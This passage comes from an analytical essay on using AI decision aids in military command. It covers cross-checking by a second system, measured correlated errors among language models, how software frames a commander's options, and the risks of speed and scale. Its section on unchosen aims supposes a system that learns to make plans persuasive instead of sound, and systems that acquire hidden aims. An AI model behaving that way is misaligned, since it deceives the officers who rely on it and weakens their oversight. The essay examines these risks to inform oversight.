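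The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* has two certified people independently calculate the safety limits for a training range. Comparing their results catches mistakes in plotting and measuring, but not mistakes in the range safety card they both start from. If the card is wrong, two perfect calculations will agree on the wrong limits. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had a similar problem when they compared two copies of the same coordinates.

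Accurate fire depends mostly on information from outside the calculation. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Marine Artillery Sensor Operations* (2021) gives five requirements for accurate predicted fire, which crews aim by calculation without trial shots. Sensor support supplies three of the five, and correct calculation is another.

Sound methods can also give different answers. The U.S. Army's *Operation of M18 Cannon Gunnery* (1970), a manual for an early artillery computer, warns that hand calculations may not match the computer's because they rely on approximations. Gunners can decide how many metres of difference to accept. Nobody has a comparable tolerance for campaign plans. If one AI recommends crossing a river in the north and another recommends crossing in the south, both plans might work or both might fail.

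Grant's plan for Vicksburg would have failed the test of consensus. If he and Sherman had been the two calculators, they would have disagreed, and the plan would have gone to someone else for scrutiny. That person would have wanted to hear Grant's reasons, and Hill and Blair do not expect an AI system to give such reasons. Perhaps several very capable AIs would all find the same brilliant plan, but a rule that requires agreement will usually favour plans that are easy to think of.

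Hill and Blair compare disagreement between AIs to adjusting fire, in which gunners expect the first shells to miss and correct their aim based on where those shells land. Unlike a shell burst, two conflicting answers don't show the size or direction of the error, so somebody still has to find out which answer is closer to the truth.

### How much would a second AI catch?

The value of a second system depends on how often both fail on the same question. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 percent of the time, so *p* = 0.05. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both are wrong is:

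- Independent errors: *p*² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent
- Correlated errors: *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), which for *r* = 0.5 is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent

The same formula gives the results for 1,000 questions at other correlations:

| Correlation of errors | Both systems wrong | Systems disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 24 |

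If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second system still catches nearly half of the first one's 50 errors, but about ten times as many get through as with independent systems. The two systems also disagree only half as often as independent ones would, so officers might take the fewer disagreements as a sign that both are working well.

### How often do language models fail together?

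*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, with three wrong options per question, the models matched about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a larger set, with more options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

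More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An army that bought both would get almost no independent check from the second.

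Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with weaker ones that anyone can download, the models' errors were much more independent, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time. On these figures, a leading model and a weaker one would disagree in roughly 35 percent of cases, and the weaker one would be wrong in more than four out of five of those. Staff who had to investigate every disagreement would soon be tempted to ignore the weaker model.

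Forecasts are closer to what a commander wants from a staff. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about future events to models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The models are now old, and Spiro's error measure makes some correlation unavoidable. Two flawless forecasters who both gave an event a 70 percent chance would make identical errors if it did not happen. Still, all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed that bias.

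Adding more models helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities, a task much like estimating enemy strength. Errors from different models had a correlation of about 0.59. When errors have a correlation of *r*, *n* estimates are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so 30 models' estimates were equivalent to about 1.65. Even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7. Some of the shared error may have come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

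Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a whole group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. The result rests on only 17 problems, and the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case the disagreement would at least have alerted someone.

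The case for using disagreement between models to judge how far to trust them is stronger. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems that answer questions about images, where models from one family shared errors and outvoted the best model. Someone who looked into why one model disagreed could sometimes recover the right answer, if they had another way to recognise it.

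Human advisers share errors too. The three D-Day weather centres worked from the same observations, and all missed the gale of 19 June. Staff officers who attended the same schools and read the same reports may well have more highly correlated errors than Spiro's figure for human forecasters. So AI and human advisers differ in degree in this respect, but the difference can be large, and buying from a different company does not reliably reduce it.

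Giving the systems different evidence would probably help more than using different software. One system could be given only aerial images, for example, and another only intercepted signals, much as the Third Army's intelligence chief kept Ultra from the officer who tracked German units. Agreement between them would be more convincing than agreement between two systems that worked from the same file.

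### Who chooses the options?

AI systems can decide which plans a commander sees. Tucker (2026) reports on a tool that is meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds. Pfaff also notes that AI shapes what people see, notice and find plausible. A commander might choose freely among three proposed attacks without realising that all three cross the same river on the same day.

Staffs have always had this power, since they drop most plans before the commander sees them. But a staff has several members, and any of them may mention a rejected plan or object to the choice. Software reports disagreement only if its designers built it to do so, and Hill and Blair's checks would keep some rejected advice from the commander.

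Software can also keep every option it rejected and, if told to avoid the river, produce ten more in a few minutes. A human staff would need hours and might resent the request. Software and a staff therefore differ only in degree in how they frame a commander's options, and a well-designed system could leave the commander better informed than a staff would.

This changes if the same system also answers the commander's questions about the options. Suppose the commander asks why no plan uses the northern bridge, and the system answers that the bridge has been destroyed. In a traditional headquarters, an engineer or a pilot could check this. If the only evidence about the bridge comes from the system that left it out of the plans, the commander can still reject them but has no independent grounds for doing so.

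### Speed and scale

More than 100,000 people use Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A fault in a system so widely used could mislead many headquarters on the same day.

Suppose 100 headquarters each have their own staff, and each staff has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging an enemy move. On average five will be wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them will be. If all 100 rely on one system with the same error rate, the average is still five, but there is a 5 percent chance that every headquarters will be wrong at once and none will have a better estimate to offer its neighbours.

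Faults have been shared on this scale before. Every Mark 14 torpedo had the same depth fault, and captains could all correct for it in the same way. Developers can likewise send a software fix to all users at once. Scale makes a mistake more serious, but it does not change what an individual commander does when approving an action.

Speed can keep a commander from checking a system's proposals. A commander who has ten minutes and one proposed target can ask where the information came from and look at the video. If 60 proposals arrive in those ten minutes, each gets ten seconds. The commander could still refuse any of them but would rarely have time to find a reason to. Hill and Blair mention a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question an AI system's recommendations. Hill and Blair treat the delay as a drawback, and it is one, but the leaders may have needed some of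 that time to make a real decision.

Naval captains who faced a similar problem ordered the ship to open fire and left the individual gun orders to the computer. They were still making a real decision about a target they had some reason to attack. A commander can likewise decide to let a system engage incoming missiles in a certain area for an hour. But someone who approves 60 separate strikes in ten minutes has really approved the system's method of choosing them, and should have examined that method beforehand.

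### Aims that the users did not choose

An AI system may also pursue aims that its users never gave it, even without enemy interference. For instance, if developers reward a system whenever officers accept its plans, it may learn to make plans persuasive instead of sound, and an officer reading one would see only a good argument.

Commanders have relied on sources and staff with hidden aims before. The Germans relied on Garbo's reports, which served the British, and the American staff in Vietnam kept its estimate of enemy strength under a ceiling. In both cases, outsiders could at least have guessed the motive. Intelligence officers know that an enemy wants to deceive them, and anyone could see why a headquarters fighting a war of attrition might want a low number. An aim that an AI acquired by accident in training is harder to guess, because it need not serve anyone's interests.

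Officers also have reputations to lose, and an army can court-martial those who lie. It can withdraw or retrain a program, but this would not deter the program the way a threat to a career deters an officer, unless the program cared about being withdrawn.

Having independently developed AIs check each other would give some protection, since two systems might not acquire the same unwanted aim. The measured correlations between AIs' errors don't help much in judging whether they would, because those errors are ordinary mistakes on test questions. Copies of one system checking each other would give hardly more protection than Garbo's invented informants gave the Germans.

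An aim that nobody chose makes an AI system different only in degree from earlier sources, instruments and staff, as long as the commander has evidence that the system does not control. If such a system also gathers the evidence, interprets it and proposes the options, the commander has nothing to compare its advice with. Approving an attack then expresses trust in the system rather than a judgement about that attack, and the commander may have taken that trust from whoever bought the system.

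This can happen even with an honest system, and preventing it may take little effort. A commander who receives a report that a village is empty and a plan to drive through it can send a patrol to look. The patrol doesn't need to understand the software, but it has to report directly to the commander before the system combines its report with other information.
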